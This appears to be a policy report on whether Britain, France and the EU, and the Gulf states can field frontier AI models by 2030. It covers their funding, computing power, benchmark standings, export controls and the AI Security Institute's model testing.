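The government supports domestic developers mainly through Sovereign AI, a public investor that began in 2025 with up to £500 million. It now has a £100 million scheme for buying research and development from start-ups. In October 2026 the government added £60 million each to the scheme and to the investment fund (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

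In November 2026 Sovereign AI joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer based in London and Bristol. The round valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Fractile's other backers include CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund. Fractile could one day reduce Britain's dependence on Nvidia, though it would still need a foreign factory to make its most advanced chips.

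With government support, Telefónica Tech is working with the start-up Cosine on what techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* calls "Britain's first sovereign frontier AI model". That is a supplier's description, and it gives no parameter count or test score. Stability AI, the London company known for image generators, has released language models, but only small ones.

Former DeepMind researchers have attracted far more money. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London and reportedly raised about $1 billion in 2026. He wants to build systems that learn mainly from their own trial and error rather than from human text. If the method works, the leaders' advantage in data might matter much less. The method would probably still need a lot of computing power, and $1 billion buys only 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia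 B200 chips.

Money and talent are available in London, but investors choose the projects, and nothing obliges a successful founder to stay. DeepMind was a British start-up until Google bought it. Ministers could now stop a similar sale under the 2021 act, and this may be the act's most useful role in AI.

### Building models or putting them to use

The government doesn't claim to be building a rival to Gemini or ChatGPT. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, says in the Treasury's announcement that Britain cannot "rely entirely" on technology built overseas. The announced package is worth a little over £600 million, less than a quarter of the price of one 100,000-chip cluster, and much of it goes to security and to the use of AI in public services. Its AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a project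 meant to protect the country will run largely on American models that the US government can cut off.

George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research body, thinks Britain is unlikely to match the largest laboratories' funding. UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI* reports that he wants Britain to create its own intellectual property and smaller models that start-ups can use.

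Wired-GOV's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) goes further, arguing that countries like Britain and Canada should stop trying to compete on model size. It says a model close to the frontier is good enough for most uses, from factories to hospitals, though not for some military ones, and that the gains come from building it into everyday work. This is a good argument about economic growth, but it holds only if somebody keeps supplying the models. A hospital that has rebuilt its work around an American model would lose more if access were cut off than one that never adopted it.

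Forethought advises middle powers to secure their supply of AI models by hosting data centers in return for guaranteed access, buying stakes in the leading developers, and using so much AI that cutting them off would hurt the sellers. It also advises them to keep the option of turning to China, and doesn't recommend that they develop frontier models themselves. The plan is weaker for Britain because Forethought's strongest threat is to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from the United States, and the firms that could do so are mainly Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and Korean. Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs many chipmakers license, is the nearest British equivalent, but its Japanese owner, SoftBank, has a large stake in OpenAI.

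### The AI Security Institute

Britain has more influence through testing AI models than through making them. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests new models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, usually before release. It has tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was one of the two government testers that measured Kimi K3, a Chinese model. An agreement to restrain frontier AI would need people who can run such tests, and few governments have them.

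The institute's access to new models depends on goodwill, as two episodes in September 2026 showed. Anthropic gave no organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, the first of its models that the institute had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the White House then asked both companies to hold back new models from the institute until American officials had examined them. The White House reversed its decision in October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), and the institute began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the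 permanence of any outcome".

To act as a treaty inspector, the institute would need a legal right to examine models, which its voluntary agreements with developers don't provide. Testing can show that a finished model is more capable than an agreement allows, but a developer that secretly broke the agreement would not submit the model. Catching such a breach would require inspectors who track chips and power use at data centers. China might also object to a close American ally as inspector, although the institute could train inspectors from other countries and publish test methods that anyone can repeat. The £120 million that the Treasury added in October is for testing and technical standards. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, which gives it a good opportunity to propose an inspection scheme.

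### Britain's prospects to 2030

Britain probably has the strongest pool of AI researchers outside the United States and China, but many of them work for American companies. London's investors can fund a promising laboratory, but neither they nor the Treasury has offered the tens of billions of dollars that a frontier developer needs. Publicly owned computing power amounts to a few thousand H100-equivalents, mostly in one machine, and the best British-owned model is far weaker than Gemini. The US government could stop a national effort by refusing to supply chips, and Alphabet could move DeepMind's work out of London.

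On those terms, a frontier model is very unlikely to be under British control by 2030 unless Britain pools its money with allies or a London start-up finds a method that needs far less computing power. A separate problem is how a treaty should classify a country that hosts frontier researchers but controls no frontier model.

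## France and the European Union: Mistral and the planned gigafactories

Britain hosts frontier researchers who work for an American owner, whereas France has a large developer of its own, Mistral. Mistral is based in Paris and trains its models in Europe, but they are well behind the best American ones. Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an französischem KI-Entwickler Mistral AI* (2026) describes it as the only EU company whose models are at least within reach of those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The EU also plans to help pay for up to seven large computing sites, called AI gigafactories. Mistral matters more to Europe's chances of reaching the frontier by 2030, because the gigafactories are unlikely to reach full size before 2029 and are not tied to a developer.

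### Mistral's owners and income

Three French researchers founded Mistral in 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's Paris laboratory. In September 2025 the company raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion of that, according to IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy. ASML received a stake of about 11%.

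A year later Mistral sold another 14% or so for €3 billion, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Samsung Electronics as the lead investor. The Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies it as the European Commission's fund, so the EU now has an indirect stake in a model developer. Other investors included Luxembourg, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia, BlackRock and several American venture funds. Deutsche Telekom announced a further €100 million in November 2026.

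The French government could block a takeover of Mistral by a buyer from outside the EU, because France's foreign investment rules cover AI. It has less control over whether Mistral earns enough to stay independent. Investors have valued the company at around 60 times its annualized revenue, which was about $400 million according to an estimate in Calcalist. The whole €3 billion funding round would not pay for one cluster of 100,000 current chips.

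Mistral's main selling point is control, since customers can run its open-weight models on their own machines. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4 is the best open model*, reports that the company is pitching its latest model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, a worry that the June cut-off did a lot to spread.

French political support may change after the presidential election in spring 2027. In November an interviewer described Mistral as a sort of personal project of President Macron and asked how it would fare under Marine Le Pen's party. Mensch rejected the description and said he had met most of the candidates, according to Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026). He also said Mistral was preparing to list its shares, probably in Europe, but not in 2026.

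### Mistral's computing power

Mistral trained its first model in 2023 on a cluster from CoreWeave, an American cloud company, with some help from Leonardo, an EU-backed supercomputer in Italy. It trained Large 3, its flagship of December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which are about as fast as H100s by Epoch AI's measure. According to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026), Mistral trained Large 4 ten months later on 3,800 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. Those chips are equivalent to about 8,700 H100s, nearly three times the computing power of the Large 3 cluster.

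Mistral hasn't published the length of the training run. If it lasted three months, and the chips ran as close to their peak speed as DeepSeek's did on V3, the run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the same amount for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three and a half years earlier. The true figure is probably lower, since that much compute would mean about 75 trillion training tokens, five times as many as DeepSeek used. Later reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, adds to the total.

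Mistral owns more chips than it used for that run. IntuitionLabs reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia GB300s near Paris, and that it has a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. The Paris chips are equivalent to a little over 30,000 H100s, or about 2.5% of the average that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had at the end of 2025, taking the upper end of the likely range. If Mistral spent all the Swedish money on chips at the same $60,000 each, its total would still be under 7% of that average.

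### Large 4 against its rivals

Mistral gave developers a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights of an improved version on 29 October. The model is a mixture-of-experts design with about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 49 billion for each token.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked the preview as the best model from outside the United States and China on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the scores on version 4.3.2 of the index and each model's average cost per test task.

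| Open-weight model | Maker | Index score | Active parameters | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 46 | 42 billion | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 45 | 40 billion | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 44 | 104 billion | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai, China | 42 | 18 billion | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 39 | 16 billion | $0.27 |
| Large 4 (preview) | Mistral, France | 38 | 49–52 billion | $1.13 |

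The formula for converting points to months works only for Epoch AI's index, so it can't be applied to these scores, but release dates give a rough minimum for the gap. Government testers were examining Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it scored six points higher than the model Mistral previewed in October. Mistral was therefore at least three months behind the leading Chinese open models. If the Institute for Progress is right that Chinese developers trail American ones by about 6.5 months, Mistral was nine or ten months behind the frontier, and possibly more.

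The version released at the end of October scores 26 on version 5.0.1 of the index, tenth of the 23 models in Maier's comparison. Artificial Analysis changed the tests, so the lower score doesn't mean the model got worse.

American companies keep their best models closed, and Mistral is well ahead of the open models they publish. Mistral reports that its released model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, compared with 40% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Mistral does much worse against the best closed models. In a blind coding comparison that Mistral published, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 78% of prompts.

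Mistral's boldest claims concern cybersecurity and need careful reading. The preview scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then patching real software vulnerabilities, which Mistral called the highest score of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1%, but they refused the tasks. On a different hacking test, they scored 37% and 27% despite declining some of the work, while Large 4 scored 16%. Mistral also says its model leads open-weight models in defensive security, but its own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows Large 4 at 51%, behind Xiaomi's model at 56% and DeepSeek's at 57%.

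Price may be a bigger problem for sales. LeMagIT's *Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) calls the cost of running the model its main defect. Xiaomi's model scores eight points higher and costs about a ninth as much per task. Mistral can still sell to customers who refuse to run Chinese models, including many in European government and defense, but that market is smaller than OpenAI's.

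### Other laboratories in Paris

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs in Paris. He thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, because a system learns too little about the physical world by predicting the next word. AMI Labs wants to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next, in a compressed form that leaves out unpredictable detail. A robot could use such a model to test a plan before acting.

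AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026 from investors in Europe, America and Asia. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has warned that it is starting from basic research, so products may take years. Like David Silver's start-up in London, the company matters mainly if language models stop improving. Its money would not sustain a conventional frontier developer for long, and nobody has shown that a world model can match the leading models at writing software or answering questions.

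Paris has other developers too. Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory, publishes open speech models. It started in 2023 with €300 million from the French businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. H Company, which raised $220 million in 2024, builds agents that operate computers. Neither is trying to build a general-purpose model to match the leaders', so if Mistral failed, France would still have experienced people but no second company ready to replace it.

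### Nuclear power, mathematicians and large campuses

France's greatest advantage is its electricity supply. Its nuclear reactors produce about two-thirds of its power, and in 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, enough to run about fifty 200-megawatt clusters all year. The surplus shrinks on cold winter evenings and isn't always available near a suitable site, but few other European countries could offer half as much.

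France also trains an unusual number of good mathematicians. Its mathematicians have won more Fields Medals, the subject's best-known prize, than those of any country except the United States. Google and Meta opened research laboratories in Paris to hire such people, and Mistral later recruited from both companies.

Investors have announced several gigawatt-scale campuses. The Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia plan one of 1.4 gigawatts at Fouju, southeast of Paris, with the first part due to open in 2028. At full size and with current chips, it could hold about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the leading American developers may have averaged at the end of 2025. Mistral may not get most of the chips, since the investors will want to rent to whoever pays most.

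### How the gigafactories would work

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together, already oversees 19 *AI factories*, supercomputing centers that give researchers and small companies computing time and technical help. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly three times as many as in the cluster Mistral used for Large 4, but scientists across Europe share JUPITER.

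A *gigafactory* is supposed to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best AI factory. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes and two phases.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Chips in first phase (H100-equivalents, minimum) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money in first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Chips at full size (H100-equivalents, minimum) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
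| Further EU money | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Power at full size (minimum) | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

Member states must at least match the EU's money, and private investors have to provide the rest. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, puts the whole plan at €30 billion, of which the EU has committed only about €1 billion. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments are still negotiating. According to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, the Commission has cut the public money it plans for the project from €20 billion to €10 billion.

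The EU may spend less than the €10 billion, because it will pay at most 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion to receive the full €1 billion. At current prices, that would buy well over 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the minimum of 100,000. A consortium that bought only the minimum could expect roughly €300 million from the EU.

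The money is payment for computing time, spread over five years from the day a site opens. Much of that time is for ready-made services that suit public offices and small firms. For heavy jobs, such as training a large model, the operator only has to try its best to provide one undivided block of chips. A frontier developer needs most of a site for months, plus more chips for experiments, and would have to negotiate for this capacity like any other customer.

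The sovereignty rules have a similar gap. An entity under European control must coordinate each site, and its core operations must stay under EU law. But American cloud companies may rent large blocks of capacity, and most of the rules do not apply to the services they sell from those blocks, although the operator must still screen the users. EuroHPC JU allows this because the sites need paying customers early on.

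The deadline for gigafactory bids has been extended repeatedly. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) set it at 12 November 2026. After a first extension to 3 December, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) gave medium-site bidders until 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. Large-site bidders have until 30 December 2026, according to *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (El Derecho). The Commission still hopes to pick winners in early 2027. Each winner then has 18 months to open its site, which points to late 2028, and up to a year to expand it once the new budget money arrives.

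Three participants in the bidding say the industry is also growing skeptical of the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Industry experts cited in the article are mainly concerned about demand, because very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Weak demand for training is a reason to doubt that the gigafactories will produce a frontier model.

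Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee was running at about 950 megawatts in September 2026. Two or three years later, one large gigafactory at its minimum size would have about a sixth of that power and roughly a tenth of the computing capacity. All seven sites at their minimum size would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what the average leading American developer may have had at the end of 2025.

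### EU model programs

The EU's own model programs are much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a project of about twenty universities, companies and computing centers, has a budget of €37.4 million to build open models that cover Europe's languages. In 2026 the Commission added the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest that offers a European team time on EU supercomputers to train an open model of at least 400 billion parameters. Large 4 is already more than twice that size, although parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. Like BLOOM's funding, the contest includes no commitment to fund a successor.

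### Speed, cost and Europe's share of computing power

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model of data centers, built for the Carnegie Endowment, and finds that delay matters more than high energy prices, which European politicians often blame for the continent's shortage of data centers. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. Chips account for most of the spending and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference, and a subsidy has to be very large to change a company's choice of country.

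At the same rate, a year's delay would cost a 150-megawatt gigafactory about $750 million, more than three times the EU's first payment to a large site. Germany ranks last in the model because its data centers take longest to get connected to the grid, while Finland ranks close behind the United States and the United Arab Emirates. A faster grid connection would probably help European sites more than another grant, especially where the queues are longest.

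The paper also estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It forecasts that France's gigawatt projects will at best match what the leaders built years earlier.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), by eight writers and researchers, projects that Europe will go from about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Its share of the world total would rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall back to slightly over 5%. France would have 37% of the European total, or nearly 8 gigawatts, and Norway and Germany would have 9% each. The forecast includes Britain and Norway in Europe, so the EU's share of the world total would be lower.

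The forecast adds up known and announced European sites and assumes that developers will build most of them. It puts the world total at about 370 gigawatts in 2031, assuming that growth slows from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by then, mainly because chipmakers can't get enough of ASML's machines. According to the forecast, some announced projects will fail and others aren't public yet. The failures seem likely to have the larger effect, because many of Europe's large campuses still lack finished financing or a grid connection. If Europe changed course and aimed for 15% of the world total, it would need about 55 gigawatts by 2031.

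The forecast counts chips by location, so a French campus with OpenAI or Microsoft as its tenant would add to France's total without helping Mistral. According to the forecast, foreign governments would still hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts a large share of the world's chips. That is plausible, though an American company could move its work elsewhere faster than France could find another tenant.

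### Whether Europe can field a frontier developer

The best evidence that Mistral can reach the frontier is how little computing power it has needed so far. Its training run for Large 4 was probably no bigger than GPT-4's and used a far smaller cluster than the leaders have, yet the model scored within eight points of the best Chinese open model. Mistral tripled its training cluster in ten months, and three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Mistral's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%. Investors have also shown they will put billions into a European developer.

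If Mistral is about ten months behind the frontier, closing the gap in two years would mean improving by around 21 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 15 for the leaders. It would also have to keep increasing its number of chips severalfold each year, which would cost tens of billions of euros by 2030. Useful research would have to stay public, and enough customers would have to pay extra for a European model while Mistral was still catching up.

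Skeptics think the leaders' advantage in computing power will keep growing. OpenAI and Anthropic can use every published method that Mistral uses and run it on many times more chips. For the skeptics to be right, extra computing power must keep producing better models, and the leaders must keep their newest methods private and prevent rivals from distilling their models. Customers would also have to prefer the best model to one they control.

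The record since 2020 supports the skeptics' doubts about reaching the frontier, but it is less clear that Mistral must fall further behind. DeepSeek and Moonshot stayed within a year of the leaders with far fewer chips, though they had a protected home market. A joint European effort might have better odds than one company, but so far governments have funded sites rather than a single developer.

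The United States could stop either effort by refusing to license chip exports, since Mistral uses Nvidia chips and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. Europe could retaliate more strongly than Britain, because ASML is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips. France would need the agreement of the Dutch government, which controls exports of those machines. Retaliation would also be risky, since the machines contain American parts and Europe would lose its own supply of chips along with everyone else.

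### France's prospects to 2030

France has the best domestic model outside the United States and China, perhaps nine or ten months behind the frontier and a few months behind China's open models. Mistral has only around 30,000 H100-equivalents of computing power near Paris, but the country has the electricity to host far more. French researchers are strong enough to run a frontier laboratory, although American companies compete for them in Paris. Private investors have supplied more capital than in any other EU country, but only about a tenth of what it would cost to match a leading developer's chips. The United States could stop the effort by withholding chips, and France could respond only with Dutch help.

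Mistral will probably still be training large models in 2030, about a year behind the leaders if its funding keeps growing. A French or European model is unlikely to reach the frontier by then, though it is more likely to than a British one.

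## The Gulf states: capital, energy and American chips

Mistral has a strong team but can't afford enough chips. The Gulf monarchies have the money, but none of their developers has matched Mistral's models. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in turning oil money and electricity into computing power. Saudi Arabia is following, and Qatar has barely begun. All three want American chips, so they need the US government's approval.

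Money is the easiest requirement for the Gulf states to meet. Their sovereign wealth funds, which invest oil and gas earnings, manage more than $5 trillion (Alexander 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). Matching the chips of an average leading American developer would cost $25–30 billion, well under 1% of that.

Cheap electricity also helps, but by the Carnegie Endowment's cost estimates, speed helps more. Alexander says the Gulf's centralized governments make decisions unusually fast, but that a few officials' bad judgment can waste a lot of money.

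### The May 2025 deal and Stargate UAE

The United States and the UAE announced the 5-gigawatt campus and a new technology partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the project.

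In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The UAE also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia is supplying the chips. The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. An executive of a state AI company said that work "never stopped" during the war with Iran, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes this first stage as almost finished. In late October, Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent*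 (2026) still reported that it was expected to open before the end of the year. At that point, the campus consisted of one nearly complete stage with 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts.

The rest of the campus would strain even the UAE's grid. At full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The four reactors at the Barakah nuclear plant supply about the same share, so the UAE would need the equivalent of a second Barakah.

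### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, Reuters reports. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that American troops use.

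Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the plan. The first phase would go ahead with better protection against air attack, but the remaining 4 gigawatts would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering underground halls and sites inside mountains. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned.

Spreading the project across many sites would make it harder to destroy but less useful for training, because large training runs work best on chips wired closely together. Developers could still serve users from the separate sites. Companies have begun to link distant sites for training, but the links are expensive, and the UAE would have to build them even though few of its own developers need them.

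The war's effect on the Gulf's capital is less clear. Before the war, the International Monetary Fund expected the UAE alone to run budget surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years. Alexander expects lower forecasts, but notes that a lasting rise in oil prices could leave some Gulf states better off. The war did give the UAE easier access to chips.

### What Washington allows

In May 2025 the press reported draft terms under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. The licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 and the same number for Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, provided both met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance equals about 80,000 H100s, more than twice what Mistral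 has near Paris. By then Microsoft also had licences for the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s in the UAE.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced case-by-case export licences with a list of approved recipients, citing the UAE's help against Iran (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles.

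Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* sets out who may now receive advanced chips without a licence:

| Recipient | Terms |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Licence-free, but state-owned companies, contractors and grant recipients do not count as agencies |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Licence-free, including their subsidiaries |
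| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | Licence-free for 270 days, then only if they have become "U.S. companies" or applied to stay on the list |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence required, with a favorable review |
| Everyone else in the UAE | Licence required, unless the Commerce Department adds them to the list |

G42's 270-day period ends around 10 April 2027. Until then it can buy as many chips as it can get, because the rule sets no quota.

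Security conditions still apply. The final recipient of a chip and all its end users must be on the list, and bans on certain uses and users remain in force. According to *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, press coverage has overstated the change, since the rule widens exceptions for recipients whom Washington approves by name and leaves the licensing system in place.

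Washington could easily withdraw much of the concession. The Commerce Department amended the regulation only for the less powerful of two classes of AI chip. For the more powerful class, it only stated how it will enforce the old requirement, and a later official could probably reverse that statement without much formality. Washington could also strike a company off the list, refuse to supply the next generation of chips, or cut off the models, as it did in June 2026. Chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running, but G42 would struggle to replace or repair them.

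American domestic politics adds to the risk. Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed in January 2025 to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. MGX then used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for the commerce secretary to testify about the export rule. The White House denies any conflict of interest. A Democratic administration might well review the concession.

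The July terms may not last even that long. Combs (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that the Commerce Department finalized another AI export rule in mid-November.

Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. That would protect its supply of chips, but the UAE would give up control of the company, and G42 would be exposed to the same kind of order that made Anthropic switch off its models.

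### How much of the campus an Emirati developer could use

Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of the campus's first gigawatt, and no public contract reserves a share for Emirati developers. G42's fifth in the 2025 draft is the best available guide to an upper limit. G42 also sells computing power to ministries, companies and foreign customers. If it devoted half of its share to its country's model developers, roughly as Google does with DeepMind, they would get about a tenth of the campus. With current chips, that works out as follows:

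| Stage | Total (H100-equivalents) | G42's fifth | A tenth for Emirati models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 215,000 | 43,000 | 21,000 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 1.1 million | 210,000 | 110,000 |
| Whole campus, 5 gigawatts | 5.4 million | 1.1 million | 540,000 |

Even the smallest figure is more than twice the size of the cluster that Mistral used to train Large 4, so an Emirati team could train a respectable model as soon as the first stage opens. The largest figure is about 40% of what the average leading American developer may have had at the end of 2025. If those developers' stocks grow 2.5 times a year, the largest figure would be 1% of one developer's stock in 2030, and the UAE is unlikely to have finished the campus by then.

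The end-user condition could shrink the Emirati share further. The approved list doesn't name the two institutions that train the country's best-known models, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the Technology Innovation Institute. A government research body may count as an agency, but a university that depends on state grants may have to apply for approval.

### Humain and Qatar

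Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created the AI company Humain in May 2025. Humain took over the government's Arabic language model and merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the national oil company. In November 2026 Aramco acquired 49% of Humain, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain's first agreement with Nvidia covered up to 500 megawatts over five years and began with 18,000 GB300s.

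Foreign customers would use much of the computing capacity in its more recent plans. In October 2026 Humain ordered about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, which need 84 megawatts. About 6,000 were due by the end of the year and the rest from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). xAI has agreed to use a separate 500-megawatt site.

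Humain's financing falls far short of its targets. It aims for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2030. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, the 2027 target would cost about $51 billion. Its owners' contributions of about $2.6 billion, a planned outside fund that hopes to start with $2.5 billion and a state lender's $667 million add up to about 11% of that. Tenants may bring their own chips, which would reduce both Humain's costs and its control. The company says it wants to rely less on its shareholders, so it needs customers who sign early, and most customers with money are foreign.

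Saudi Arabia also lacks the UAE's status. No other state in the Middle East, including Israel, has comparable access to American technology, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Humain still depends on individual licences, which can take months to obtain.

Qatar's investment authority launched Qai, its own AI infrastructure company, in December 2025 and announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Qatar had about a tenth of the Gulf's roughly 1 gigawatt of data-center capacity, built or under construction, at the end of 2024. Most of that served ordinary cloud computing, and Qatar has no language model comparable to its neighbors'.

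### K2, Falcon and ALLaM

MBZUAI develops the K2 line of models, which has no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2. It built K2 Think, released with G42 in September 2025, on the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. MBZUAI claimed that K2 Think, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned as well as open models many times its size. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this, finding that the training data contained about half the problems in one of the mathematics tests MBZUAI had used as evidence.

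MBZUAI trained its next base model, K2-V2, from scratch. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. When K2-V2 was released in December 2025, Artificial Analysis gave it 46 points on the version of its index then in use, compared with 73 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. MBZUAI published the model's training data and code along with its weights, which few developers do. In January 2026 it released K2 Think V2, which is built on K2-V2 instead of the Chinese model.

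K2-V2 shows that Abu Dhabi has people who can run a large training job from start to finish, though the job was small relative to the chips the UAE can now buy. At the speed assumed earlier for Mistral's cluster, the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 could repeat the run in under three days.

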